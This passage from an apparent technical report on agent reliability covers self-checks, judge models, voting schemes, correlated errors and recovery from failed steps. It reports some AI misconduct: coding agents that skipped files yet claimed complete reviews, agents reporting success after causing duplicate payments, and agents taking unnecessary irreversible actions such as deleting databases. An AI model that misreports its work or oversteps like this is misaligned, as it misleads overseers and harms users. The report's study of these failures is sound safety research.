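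Stronger models also seem to gain less. The strongest models in this study, two versions of Gemini Pro, gained only one or two points on the harder questions. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also reports that extra self-correction does little for reasoning models and takes a lot of time. The share of their own errors that models detect varies widely too, from 10% to 82% across three models in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026). A builder who wants to rely on self-checks therefore has to measure how well they work for each model and step.

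Part of the problem is that models are less likely to correct errors in their own text. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same errors either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. Across 14 non-reasoning models, the correction rate was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap.

A fresh copy of the model needs more than the output to check it, even if the output is presented as someone else's work. Tsui tried this with errors that models had really made and left uncorrected, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors.

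### A separate model as judge

Suppose a judge reads only the agent's report that it entered all 400 invoices and that every row is complete. The agent would write the same report whether or not it had misread an amount, so the judge's verdict can't depend on the mistake. The judge's catch rate therefore equals its false rejection rate, and the error rate among accepted states is the same as it would be without a check.

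Real summaries usually contain some signs of trouble, but they can also hide it. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap.

What a verifier needs to read depends on the error. Wang and colleagues found an incorrect verification in 44 of the 95 failed runs. Some of these runs began with a fabricated fact, which the verifier could have exposed by looking for its source. Others began with a corrupted handoff, and to catch that, the verifier needed the user's original request.

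In the payment run, the judge should therefore get the invoice and the purchase order rather than the agent's explanation. Ideally, the judge works out the total due without seeing the agent's amount, and a program compares the two. A judge can also check whether the goods on the invoice are the same as those on the order, which no simple program can do. The judge's check requires at least one model call per invoice and belongs after step three, once every invoice has an order.

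Using a different model as the judge helps only if that model makes different mistakes. Two checks that each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1% if they were independent. But if the second misses half of the errors that get past the first, they miss 5%. Checks can also miss the same errors when they rely on the same evidence. Wang and colleagues cite a study of approval monitors in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors relied on a source they shared. A rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety.

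Judges have trouble with long runs even when they can read the whole run. Rahman and colleagues asked six frontier models to find the first mistake in runs from their TRAVERSE benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the flawed software runs, naming the right step in 26.8% of them, and GPT-5.5 did best on the flawed computer-use runs, with 32.3%. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake in about half of the flawed runs in each field.

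Rahman and colleagues conclude that it is easier for judges to tell whether a run contains a mistake. Their precision and recall figures imply these approximate catch rates and false rejection rates:

| Judge | Software: catch rate | Software: false rejection rate | Computer use: catch rate | Computer use: false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 98% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 48% | 97% | 70% |
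| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 34% | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 92% | 51% |

The judges' F1 scores look much better than these rates, especially in computer use, where the best was 88%. A judge that rejected every computer-use run would score 86%, because three quarters of those runs in the benchmark contain a mistake. A harness that redid every run GPT-5.5 rejected would redo more than half of the correct software runs.

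These rates are for whole runs, and checking between steps is easier because the judge sees only one output. The best judge found the first mistake in 63% of the flawed science runs, which typically had about ten steps. The science tasks differ in more than length, but Rahman and colleagues report that within each field, too, errors in locating the mistake are largest on the longest runs. It is therefore better to call a judge after each important step than once at the end.

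### Training a judge to find mistakes

Rahman and colleagues also trained their own judge, Scout. It has only 4 billion parameters, but they report that it locates mistakes better than the frontier models, even in scientific tasks it wasn't trained on.

Rahman and colleagues started with their labelled software and computer-use runs. Gemini 3 Flash read each run with its labels and explained why each step was correct or wrong. They kept an explanation only if its verdicts matched the labels. Scout first learned to imitate these explanations on 1,904 runs, without the labels in its input. Then, during reinforcement learning, it wrote four analyses of each run and learned to favour those with higher rewards.

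Designing Scout's reward was the difficult part. Suppose a run has 30 steps, three of them wrong. If Scout received a reward only for labelling all 30 correctly, it would almost never receive one. Averaging its recall on correct steps and its recall on wrong steps would be too generous. Let *R*c be the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, and *R*i the share of wrong steps that it labels wrong. If Scout calls every step correct, *R*c is 1 and *R*i is 0, so their average is 0.5 even though Scout has found none of the errors.

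The reward is the product of the two recalls, so it is 0 in this case and also when Scout labels every step as wrong. If Scout finds two of the three wrong steps and accepts 24 of the 27 correct ones, the reward is 0.67 × 0.89, or about 0.59. In this report's terms, the reward is catch rate × (1 − false rejection rate), with both rates measured on steps.

Early in training, if none of the four analyses finds a wrong step, the product is 0 for all four and Scout has nothing to learn from. The product therefore counts for only 70% of the reward, and the other 30% depends on whether Scout correctly says that the run contains a mistake. For runs without mistakes, the 70% goes to analyses that call every step correct.

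Scout can also choose among several attempts at a task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks with an average of five candidate runs each, the runs it chose succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a fairer comparison because it chose from the same candidates. It reached 84.3%, about five tasks fewer than Scout. On the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, success rose only from 75.6% to 78.0%.

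This is good evidence that a small, specially trained judge can be useful, but choosing among finished runs differs from checking a step. Choosing requires several complete runs, and the company can't pay its suppliers five times and keep the best result. A builder who wanted to use Scout between steps would first have to measure what share of errors it catches there.

### Human review

People can judge meaning and find out things that no agent can look up, but their time is limited. At one minute per invoice, checking all 400 would take almost seven hours. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

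People also miss errors. In another study that Wang and colleagues cite, 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. A clerk who gets a payment file with the question "Approve?" may do the same. It is better to show the clerk the original invoice next to its payment line and ask whether the amounts and supplier match.

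In the payment run, a person should decide on flagged invoices after step four. Before step six, a person should also approve large payments and payments to accounts that have recently changed.

The amount of review a system needs is hard to predict from its accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

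### Where to put the checks

The strongest checks belong right before irreversible actions. In Rahman and colleagues' runs, one model judge flagged 65 unsafe actions, such as overwriting files and deleting databases. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. A simple pattern search would have missed 77% of them, so a list of forbidden words is poor protection. It is safer to withhold permissions the agent doesn't need and make every remaining irreversible action pass a check. In the payment run, only the harness should be able to submit a file to the bank.

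A check is also valuable right after a step whose output many other steps use. A wrong exchange rate spoils every invoice in that currency, so a person can reasonably spend five minutes checking the rate but not each invoice. The table from step one is worth checking for the same reason. Waiting until the end is risky because, in the failed command-line runs described earlier, an error could typically be repaired only within one step.

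Exact checks that take little compute are worth running wherever they apply, even after steps that rarely fail. They rarely reject correct outputs, so they do little harm when there is no error to catch.

For more expensive or less exact checks, the builder can compare what the check saves with what it costs. Let *e* be the step's error rate, *d* the catch rate and *L* the cost of an error that gets through. The check saves *edL* per output on average. It costs *c* to run, plus (1 − *e*)*fm* for the correct outputs it rejects, where *f* is the false rejection rate and *m* the cost of dealing with each rejection.

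Suppose the agent misreads one invoice in 1,000 and a judge catches 80% of these errors. Each judgement costs 2 cents, and the judge also rejects 5% of the invoices the agent read correctly, which a clerk then reviews for 2 euros each. The judge therefore costs about 12 cents per invoice, including 10 cents for the clerk. If an uncaught error costs 1,000 euros, the judge prevents losses averaging 80 cents per invoice, well above its cost. If an error costs only 50 euros, the judge prevents losses of just 4 cents per invoice, and the company should use it only for larger invoices.

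## Splitting the work and voting on each step

Some steps have no good check. A program can't decide whether "site services, March" on an invoice means the "scaffolding, phase 2" on the order, and a judge may reject so many correct answers that using it does more harm than good. In these cases, the harness can run the step several times and accept the most common answer. Voting only requires the right answer to come up more often than any wrong one, whereas choosing among finished runs with a judge such as Scout requires a model that can recognise good work.

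*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took this idea furthest. Its system, MAKER, carried out more than a million dependent steps without an error, even though the small model it used got roughly one step in a thousand wrong on its own.

### One move per call

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests that Meyerson and colleagues cite, leading models of 2025 could write out the whole solution for five or six disks, but almost always failed with more.

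MAKER handles each move like this:

1. The harness starts a new model call. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. The model replies with one move and the position that results from it.
3. The harness discards any reply that is too long or malformed, and asks again.
4. It counts identical replies until one of them is *k* votes ahead of every other.
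5. It puts the winning move and position into the prompt for the next call.

No call includes the earlier conversation, so the model can't imitate its own earlier mistakes. It can still be given a wrong position if one wins a vote. The format test catches some of these, because it also checks that every disk from 1 to 20 appears exactly once.

### How large a lead the vote needs

Suppose each reply is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and all the wrong replies agree on the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. Swapping right and wrong in every vote gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The first sequence has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as the second. That ratio is the same for every such pair, so the right answer wins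 with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ). A chain of *s* steps then succeeds with probability

(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

For a chain of a million steps to succeed 95% of the time, each step can fail only about once in 20 million tries. If a model is right 99.9% of the time on each step, requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes gives the whole chain a 37% chance of success, and requiring a three-vote lead raises that to 99.9%. At 99% accuracy, a three-vote lead gives 36% and a four-vote lead gives 99%.

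| Accuracy of one reply | Lead needed for 1,000 steps | For a million steps | For a billion steps | Average votes per step, million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 5 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| 60% | 25 | 42 | 59 | 210 |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length, because each extra vote of lead divides the risk of a wrong decision by about *p*/(1 − *p*). At 99.9% accuracy that is a factor of 999, so a chain a thousand times as long needs about one more vote per step. The last row shows how quickly the number of votes needed rises as accuracy approaches one half.

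### Why large subtasks are expensive

The harness could also ask for *m* moves in one call and vote on the whole sequence. The correct sequence would still beat its closest rival, one with a single mistake, by the same ratio as before. But a reply is entirely correct with probability only *p*ᵐ, and most faulty sequences match no other reply, so they don't help decide the vote. The cost per step therefore grows exponentially with *m*, in proportion to 1/*p*ᵐ⁻¹.

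For a million steps at 99% accuracy and a 95% target, the formulas give these figures:

| Steps per call | Replies without a mistake | Lead needed | Cost per step (one attempt without voting = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 90% | 4 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 37% | 3 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 3 | 70,000 |

This is a strong argument against voting on very large subtasks but a weak one for splitting a job into single moves. Ten steps per call would cost only about 10% more than one step per call. It might even cost less, because every call repeats the instructions, and Meyerson and colleagues ignore this by assuming that cost is proportional to the number of steps.

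### A million moves without an error

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated each model's error rate on a random sample of steps, then calculated what a 95% chance of success would cost with each model. Among the proprietary models, the cheapest choice was gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but the reduction was too small to offset the higher price of their calls.

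MAKER used a lead of three votes and a limit of 750 tokens per reply, and it got all 1,048,575 moves right. Three votes were enough for most steps, and the number of undecided steps fell exponentially after that.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The model didn't have to work out a plan because the prompt contained the whole strategy: if the smallest disk didn't move last turn, move it one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves it in place. Correct answers to the same step are also always identical, so the harness could compare them exactly. In the payment run, "Müller GmbH" and "Mueller GmbH" would count as different answers unless ordinary code normalised the names first.

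Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could also have checked every move or solved the puzzle outright. The run is good evidence that voting can suppress random slips over a very long chain, but it doesn't test voting on steps that a program can't check, where voting is most needed.

An extension in the same paper deals with the missing plan by having the model itself split a multiplication into two simpler problems, while other calls vote on how to split it and how to combine the results. With enough votes, the system solved all the test problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. Multiplication still has exact answers, so this removes only one of the limits. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) fits MAKER into a general theory of error correction between agents, but describes the match as structural. The theory covers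 agents that certify each other's claims by fixed rules, whereas MAKER relies on random repetition.

### The step that took 18 votes

Step 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the third peg's list was 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2. The right move was to put the top disk, number 2, on disk 13. Some replies treated the first number as the top disk and moved 13 onto 14 instead.

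Luck may have helped the right answer here. Of the replies that made this wrong move, some wrote the 13 at the start of the list and others at the end. MAKER compares positions as well as moves, so it counted these as two different answers. A vote on the move alone would have combined them into one wrong answer with more votes.

If a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, voting lowers accuracy. Suppose each vote has a 40% chance of being right and there is only one possible wrong answer. The right answer then wins only 23% of the time if voting stops at a lead of three votes, and 2% of the time if it stops at a lead of ten. One such step would limit the whole chain to at most that success rate.

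Steps that are merely harder than average can also ruin a chain. Suppose a million-step chain has an accuracy of 99.9% on all but 100 steps, where it is 70%. Average accuracy stays at 99.9%, but with a lead of three, the chance of success drops from 99.9% to 0.05%. A lead of nine would bring it back to 95%, but would take three times as many votes, because the harness can't identify the hard steps and has to use the larger lead on all of them.

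Meyerson and colleagues looked for such steps by counting collisions, meaning steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If every step had the same error rate, there should have been no more than one or two collisions in the whole run. There were many more when they allowed long replies and used a parser that repaired formatting mistakes. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, often because the reasoning had become confused and circular. Discarding long and malformed replies barely changed the average accuracy, but it removed some of the collisions. When voting on steps, it is therefore better to discard a malformed answer than to repair it.

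A small pilot can easily miss the hard steps. When Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong both times. That result is compatible with up to about 300 such double errors in a million steps. The formula's predicted rate of one wrong decision in a billion is even harder to confirm. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli made this argument about redundant programs at NASA. They argued that at very low failure rates, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently.

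### Independent programmers, common mistakes

Engineers tried voting on software outputs long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million more.

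The programs were very reliable: six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently (calculated from the paper's test statistic). On two tests, eight programs failed. Programmers at different universities made the same mistakes, so shared teachers can't explain them. For instance, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a line if the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, not only if it is 0.

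Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded only that voting might be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it was useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Combining 23 models with three programming languages produced 69 programs, 48 of which passed the first 200 tests. On the million further tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Most of these failures came from one geometry mistake. To find the smallest circle around three points, many agents computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

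Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, which Ron and colleagues call the strongest evidence yet for the method. But most of the improvement comes from outvoting one bad program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs average only about 173 failures. The shared mistake is much harder to outvote. The counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs having it, in which case 31% of all groups of three would have at least two programs with the mistake. The worst groups all failed 419 times.

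### How often language models fail together

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much of the theoretical benefit of voting remains in practice. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems, and the researchers simulated majority votes among three or five programs. Reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five, about 44% of the gain that independent failures would have brought. When all the programs came from the same model, as MAKER's votes do, voting achieved only about 25% of the gain expected from independent failures.

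Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference, which is some evidence against Meyerson and colleagues' suggestion of rewording the prompt between votes. Failures also coincided more on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input. The models were older and the problems were chosen to be neither easy nor nearly impossible, so the percentages won't carry over directly to a simple step in a chain. But a second model will probably still add more diversity than a second prompt.

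Different models' errors are still far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even when they came from different companies.

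MAKER's formula assumes a single rival answer, so it already allows for wrong answers that agree, but it doesn't allow for errors that cluster on the same inputs. When errors cluster this way, adding more models may help little. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. If the three err by similar amounts, averaging their forecasts reduces the mean squared error by only about 15%, compared with 67% for three independent forecasters.

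Adding weaker voters can lower accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of them, so a check that could recognise the right answer would have been far more accurate than the vote.

Letting the voters discuss their answers first is risky for the same reason. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 failed debates between agents by hand and found that 65% of the errors arose because agents reinforced each other's false assumptions. In another 17%, an agent gave the right answer but the final selection missed it.

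In the payment run, voting would work well against occasional misreadings of invoices. If the agent reads each of 400 invoices correctly with probability 99.9%, independently each time, accepting a reading only once it leads by two votes raises the chance of a correct table from 67% to 99.96%. Like retries, voting can't correct a misreading of "1.250,00" if the model doesn't know the notation, so the control total should still come first.

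To check whether a step's errors are independent, the builder can run it twice on inputs with known answers and count how often both attempts are wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, independent errors would coincide about once in a million inputs, so even one double error among a few thousand invoices suggests the errors are related. The builder should then look for what the invoices that failed twice have in common before adding more votes.

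As with retries, the attempts must leave no trace, so the voters may propose a payment file but not submit one.

### When splitting the work hurts

A step that receives too little information can fail every time, however many votes the harness collects. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of single agents with teams. It covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure, each with the same tools and total budget. In a centralised team, one agent assigns the work and reviews the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate, and a hybrid team combines the two structures. Independent agents work alone, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.

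| Structure | Financial analysis | Sequential planning | All six benchmarks | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 34.9% | 56.8% | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Centralised | 63.1% | 28.2% | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Decentralised | 60.9% | 33.2% | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 60.4% | 34.6% | 45.2% | 5.1 |
| Independent | About 55% | 17.0% | 37.0% | 17.2 |

On financial analysis, the centralised team did 80.8% better than a single agent, in relative terms. On planning, every team did worse, by 39% to 70%. The recorded runs suggest why. An analyst's question about a merger splits naturally into news, official filings and effects on operations, which three agents can research at the same time. The planning tasks came from Minecraft, where crafting a wall takes three moves: looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a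 second and the crafting to a third, although the first two jobs were unnecessary. Messages between the agents then used up budget they needed for thinking.

Kim, Gu and colleagues blame the sequential nature of the planning tasks, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the Towers of Hanoi is fully sequential and MAKER split it into a million pieces. MAKER passed on the complete position every time, had a plan that worked and could use as many calls as it needed, whereas the teams in Minecraft had to summarise their knowledge in messages and share a fixed budget. The study also isn't evidence against voting, since its independent agents never voted.

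Adding agents tended to hurt performance when a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks. The statistical support for this threshold is only moderate, but if it holds, a single agent is the better choice more often today than it was with the 2025 models in the study.

### The 17-fold figure

In the study, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times. This cannot mean 17 times as many failed tasks, because a single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks, so even a team that failed every task would have less than twice as many failures.

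The 17.2 is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on an analysis of the tokens in recorded runs. Kim, Gu and colleagues report that the number of failed tasks rose by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3. The averages in the table are consistent with this, since independent agents failed 63% of the tasks, 1.18 times as many as a single agent.

The trace-level figure also didn't predict performance. Its effect was close to zero once the statistical model took other features of the teams into account (*p* = 0.66, where values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant). It seemed to matter more on tasks where a single agent did well, but that result wasn't significant after correcting for the number of effects tested. The model could hardly have isolated the effect of amplification, because it used one fixed value for each of the five structures. On financial analysis,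 the independent agents comfortably beat the single agent despite their amplification figure of 17.2.

A better reason for caution is that information often gets lost between agents. Of the 1,642 recorded team runs that *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) uses, 53.3% contain some misalignment between agents, such as a delegated task that went off target. The rate was 63% for one framework, MetaGPT, whose runs typically had four handoffs. If each handoff carried the same independent risk of misalignment, it would be about 22%.

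Splitting a step is worthwhile only if the parts are reliable enough to offset the errors added by the new handoff. Suppose a step succeeds 98% of the time, and each half would succeed 99.5% of the time. If the handoff between the halves loses something important in 2% of runs, the split step succeeds only 97% of the time.

In the payment run, reading can be split by invoice, because each invoice contains everything the agent needs to read it. Flagging discrepancies has to be split by purchase order, with all the invoices for an order in the same call. An agent that saw only one of the three 500-euro invoices against the 1,250-euro order would not find a problem, and neither would any other voter given the same invoice.

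## Recovering when a check fails

A check or a vote only decides whether later steps may use an output. If the output fails, the harness has to repair it and everything other steps have already built on it. This is simple when the check runs right after the step and the step has changed nothing besides its output, but much harder when the error is found late.

Suppose the company splits its 400 invoices into two payment files, and the clerk delivers the control total only after the bank has paid one of them. The total is 1,248.75 euros higher than the sum of the table. By then, the supplier has received 1.25 euros, the ledger shows the payment, and the other file is waiting. The repair should go in this order:

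1. Stop every step that uses the rejected output. The harness holds back the waiting file, because errors in it are still easy to correct. Work that doesn't depend on the table can continue.

2. Find the assumption or guarantee that broke. Here it is step one's guarantee that the amounts match the invoices. If every step kept its contract, the contract itself is wrong, and repeating the work won't help.

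3. Mark everything derived from the wrong output. In this case, that is the row in the table, the line in the payment file, the ledger entry and the payment.

4. Choose a repair for each marked item. The row needs the right amount, while the payment needs a second payment to go with it.

5. Run the checks again on the repaired output and on every later output that uses it. The corrected amount also has to go back through step four, because it might exceed what is left on the purchase order.

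Partly recovering from an error may help little. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that recovered completely finished more of their tasks, but those that recovered only partly did about as well as those that didn't recover at all.

### Tracing what a wrong output has reached

Rerunning everything after step one would be safe but would repeat the work on 399 correct invoices. To repeat less, the harness needs a record of which values each step read.

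*REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds such a record for a related problem, in which a user changes an instruction while the agent is working. The system records every field a step reads, including fields that only decided which branch the workflow took. When a value changes, the system finds the steps that read it, then the steps that used their outputs. It cancels affected steps that are running, doesn't start those that are waiting, and recomputes those that have finished. It leaves all other steps alone.

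In the payment run, a corrected amount would affect the payment line and the file's total, but not the match with the purchase order if step three read only the supplier and the order number. A step that counts invoices depends on which rows exist, so REVISE records that kind of dependence too.

When the record is incomplete, REVISE recomputes everything after the earliest conflict, or restarts the whole workflow if it can't find a safe starting point. It also checks each result again just before releasing it, in case something has changed. In 300 tests with badly timed changes, it released no outdated results. REVISE used 41% to 56% fewer model calls than a full restart, but it did no better than a restart in the 48 cases without detailed records.

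Such records are precise only if each step receives just the inputs it needs. If one agent does the whole job in a single session, anything it writes after reading the 1.25 may depend on that number.

### Choosing a repair

| Repair | When it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Retry the step | The error was a random slip and left no trace elsewhere. | The agent makes the same mistake again. |
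| Restore a saved state | Someone saved the state before the error, and the cause isn't in that state. | The faulty plan comes back with the state. |
| Revise the plan | The plan or the instructions were wrong. | The agent keeps the false belief behind the old plan. |
| Compensate | The effect has left the chain, and an action exists that offsets it. | The offsetting action fails or comes too late. |
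| Hand over to a person | Nobody can tell from the logs what happened, or no automatic repair is safe. | The person is slow or gets too little information. |

*Diagnosis Before Recovery* (2026) argues that the repair should depend on the kind of failure. For example, an agent that doesn't know Continental number notation needs a new instruction rather than a retry or a restore.

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs. An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 of them (31%). Agents responded in 34 runs, usually with a new plan or a retry. None of these responses removed the wrong state completely, and only four removed part of it. Because the sample contains only failures, it doesn't measure how often recovery works.

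Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the brief or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated the error. In the remaining four, the error had spread to state that the agent shared with other agents. These figures are also Claude's judgements rather than test results.

New plans failed for a similar reason. The coordinating agent in Magentic-One often noticed that it was looping and made a new plan, but it kept the false belief that had caused the loop and soon got stuck in another way. In the payment run, an agent might believe that all its amounts are right and that the control total is off because an invoice is missing. It might search the mailbox, then ask the supplier for a copy, then add up the table again, without ever looking at the invoice that says "1.250,00".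 Before an agent replans, the harness should list the facts behind the old plan and have each one checked against its source.

Even imperfect recovery is valuable in a long chain. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a correct run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently at each step. Without recovery, about 11% of runs last 100 steps. If the agent also has a 25% chance per step of removing the error, about 64% do. The rates are invented, but the example shows why it matters that the response to a failed check removes the error itself.

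### What the agent should remember

Repairing a table may not be enough if the old mistake is still in the agent's context, because self-conditioning can lead the model to repeat it. Deleting the mistake from the context might prevent this, but the context is also the agent's record of its actions in the outside world, and deleting an entry doesn't undo the action.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this on tasks such as filling in a weekly plan. They froze 319 tasks at a point where an agent had saved a wrong entry, edited the agent's history but always left the wrong entry itself in place, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue. The score is the share of the next few unfinished or wrong entries that ended up right.

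| History given to the model | Entries right |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% |
| With a neutral note | 51% |
| With a note that names the mistake and gives the right value | 66% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had saved the right value | 44% |

The rewritten history led to worse results than no edit, although it contained the right value. The model may not return to work that appears finished, but that can't fully explain the result, because most of the loss fell on entries the edit hadn't touched. The note also came as a message from the user, while the rewritten value appeared in the agent's own action, so the two differed in more than truthfulness.

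In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues also varied whether a database change had gone through. When it had not, a receipt that reported success lowered task success to 28%, compared with 45% for a receipt that reported failure. When it had, the success receipt raised task success from 38% to 49%.

This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that deleting old turns can help with a running total, because that task has no outside state to misreport. For most chains, though, the harness should correct the outside state before the context. A fresh context with the current state and a short, true note about the mistake is probably the safest choice. *AgentRewind* (2026) similarly restores the agent's context and environment together, but keeps a memory of earlier attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool for returning to an earlier state with a lesson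 about what went wrong.

### Why a restored agent may pay twice

According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), a harness can always roll back an agent's beliefs by shortening the context, but it can only partly roll back the state of the world. For example, *ChronoMem* (2026) can return an agent's entire long-term memory to an earlier version, but it isn't designed to undo effects on outside services. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that rollback is the rarest capability in systems with persistent memory, and that rollback of outside effects is rarer still.

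Restoring only the agent can make things worse. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500, crashes and returns to a state saved before the transfer. It no longer has a record of paying, so it pays again. The bank would normally recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but the agent generates a new number for the second payment. In the paper's test with a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

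Duplicate detection usually assumes that a program will repeat a request exactly. A language model writes the request again each time, and small rounding differences in the hardware can change the wording even when random sampling is off. Zheng and colleagues found that none of the 12 agent frameworks they examined ensures that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

The same thing happens without a restore. Agents often write a short program that makes several changes, and if it fails halfway, they rewrite it and run it again. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, replayed recorded runs in which this had happened naturally. In 30 of 143 cases (an estimated rate of about 25% after weighting), the agent then did harm that remained at the end of the run. It repeated an effect in 20 of these cases, deleted something in four and made a new mistake in six, such as ordering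 the wrong product. Nearly all the cases come from one simulated shop, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

A lost reply is harder still, because the agent can't tell whether its payment failed, went through or is still on its way. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on such faults. The six strongest usually looked up the result before trying again. When the action had gone through and only the reply was lost, they repeated it in 0.5% of cases. When the request was still on its way, they found nothing and sent it again, which led to a duplicate in 56% of cases.

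Li proves that checking before resending can't solve this problem unless there is a known limit on the delay. Until a delayed request takes effect, an agent can't distinguish it from a lost one. To be sure of finishing the job after a lost request, the agent must eventually resend it, so it may also resend a request that is only delayed, and both may then take effect. Agents also reported success in 90% of the runs where they had caused a duplicate, so a person reading the final report would rarely notice the duplicate.

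### Keys and logs

The standard remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the sender attaches to a request. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. In Li's tests, letting agents attach a key to every action lowered the share of runs with duplicates from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key when they retried, for example by adding "-retry1".

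The harness should therefore create the key and reuse it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests naming the key after the run and the step. A payment key should instead identify the debt, for example by supplier and invoice number, because a run restarted the next day would have a new run number and so a new key. In an example from *Mnemosyne* (2026), an agent tries to charge a card twice by changing the key, and the system refuses because both charges would settle the same obligation.

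Two easier ways of making keys don't work well. When Trofimov and Novikov let a small model choose its own identifiers in 17 cases, it often gave the same operation a new identifier. They also considered using the content of the request as the key. This would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful cases, but would also have blocked necessary actions in 30 cases, such as putting a product back in the cart after emptying it. In the payment run, such a key could block the second of two genuine 500-euro invoices from the same supplier.

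A key prevents duplicates, but the harness also needs a log to know what it has already done. It writes an entry before each payment and adds the bank's answer afterwards. After a crash, the entry for an invoice determines what happens next:

| Log entry | What the harness does |
|---|---|
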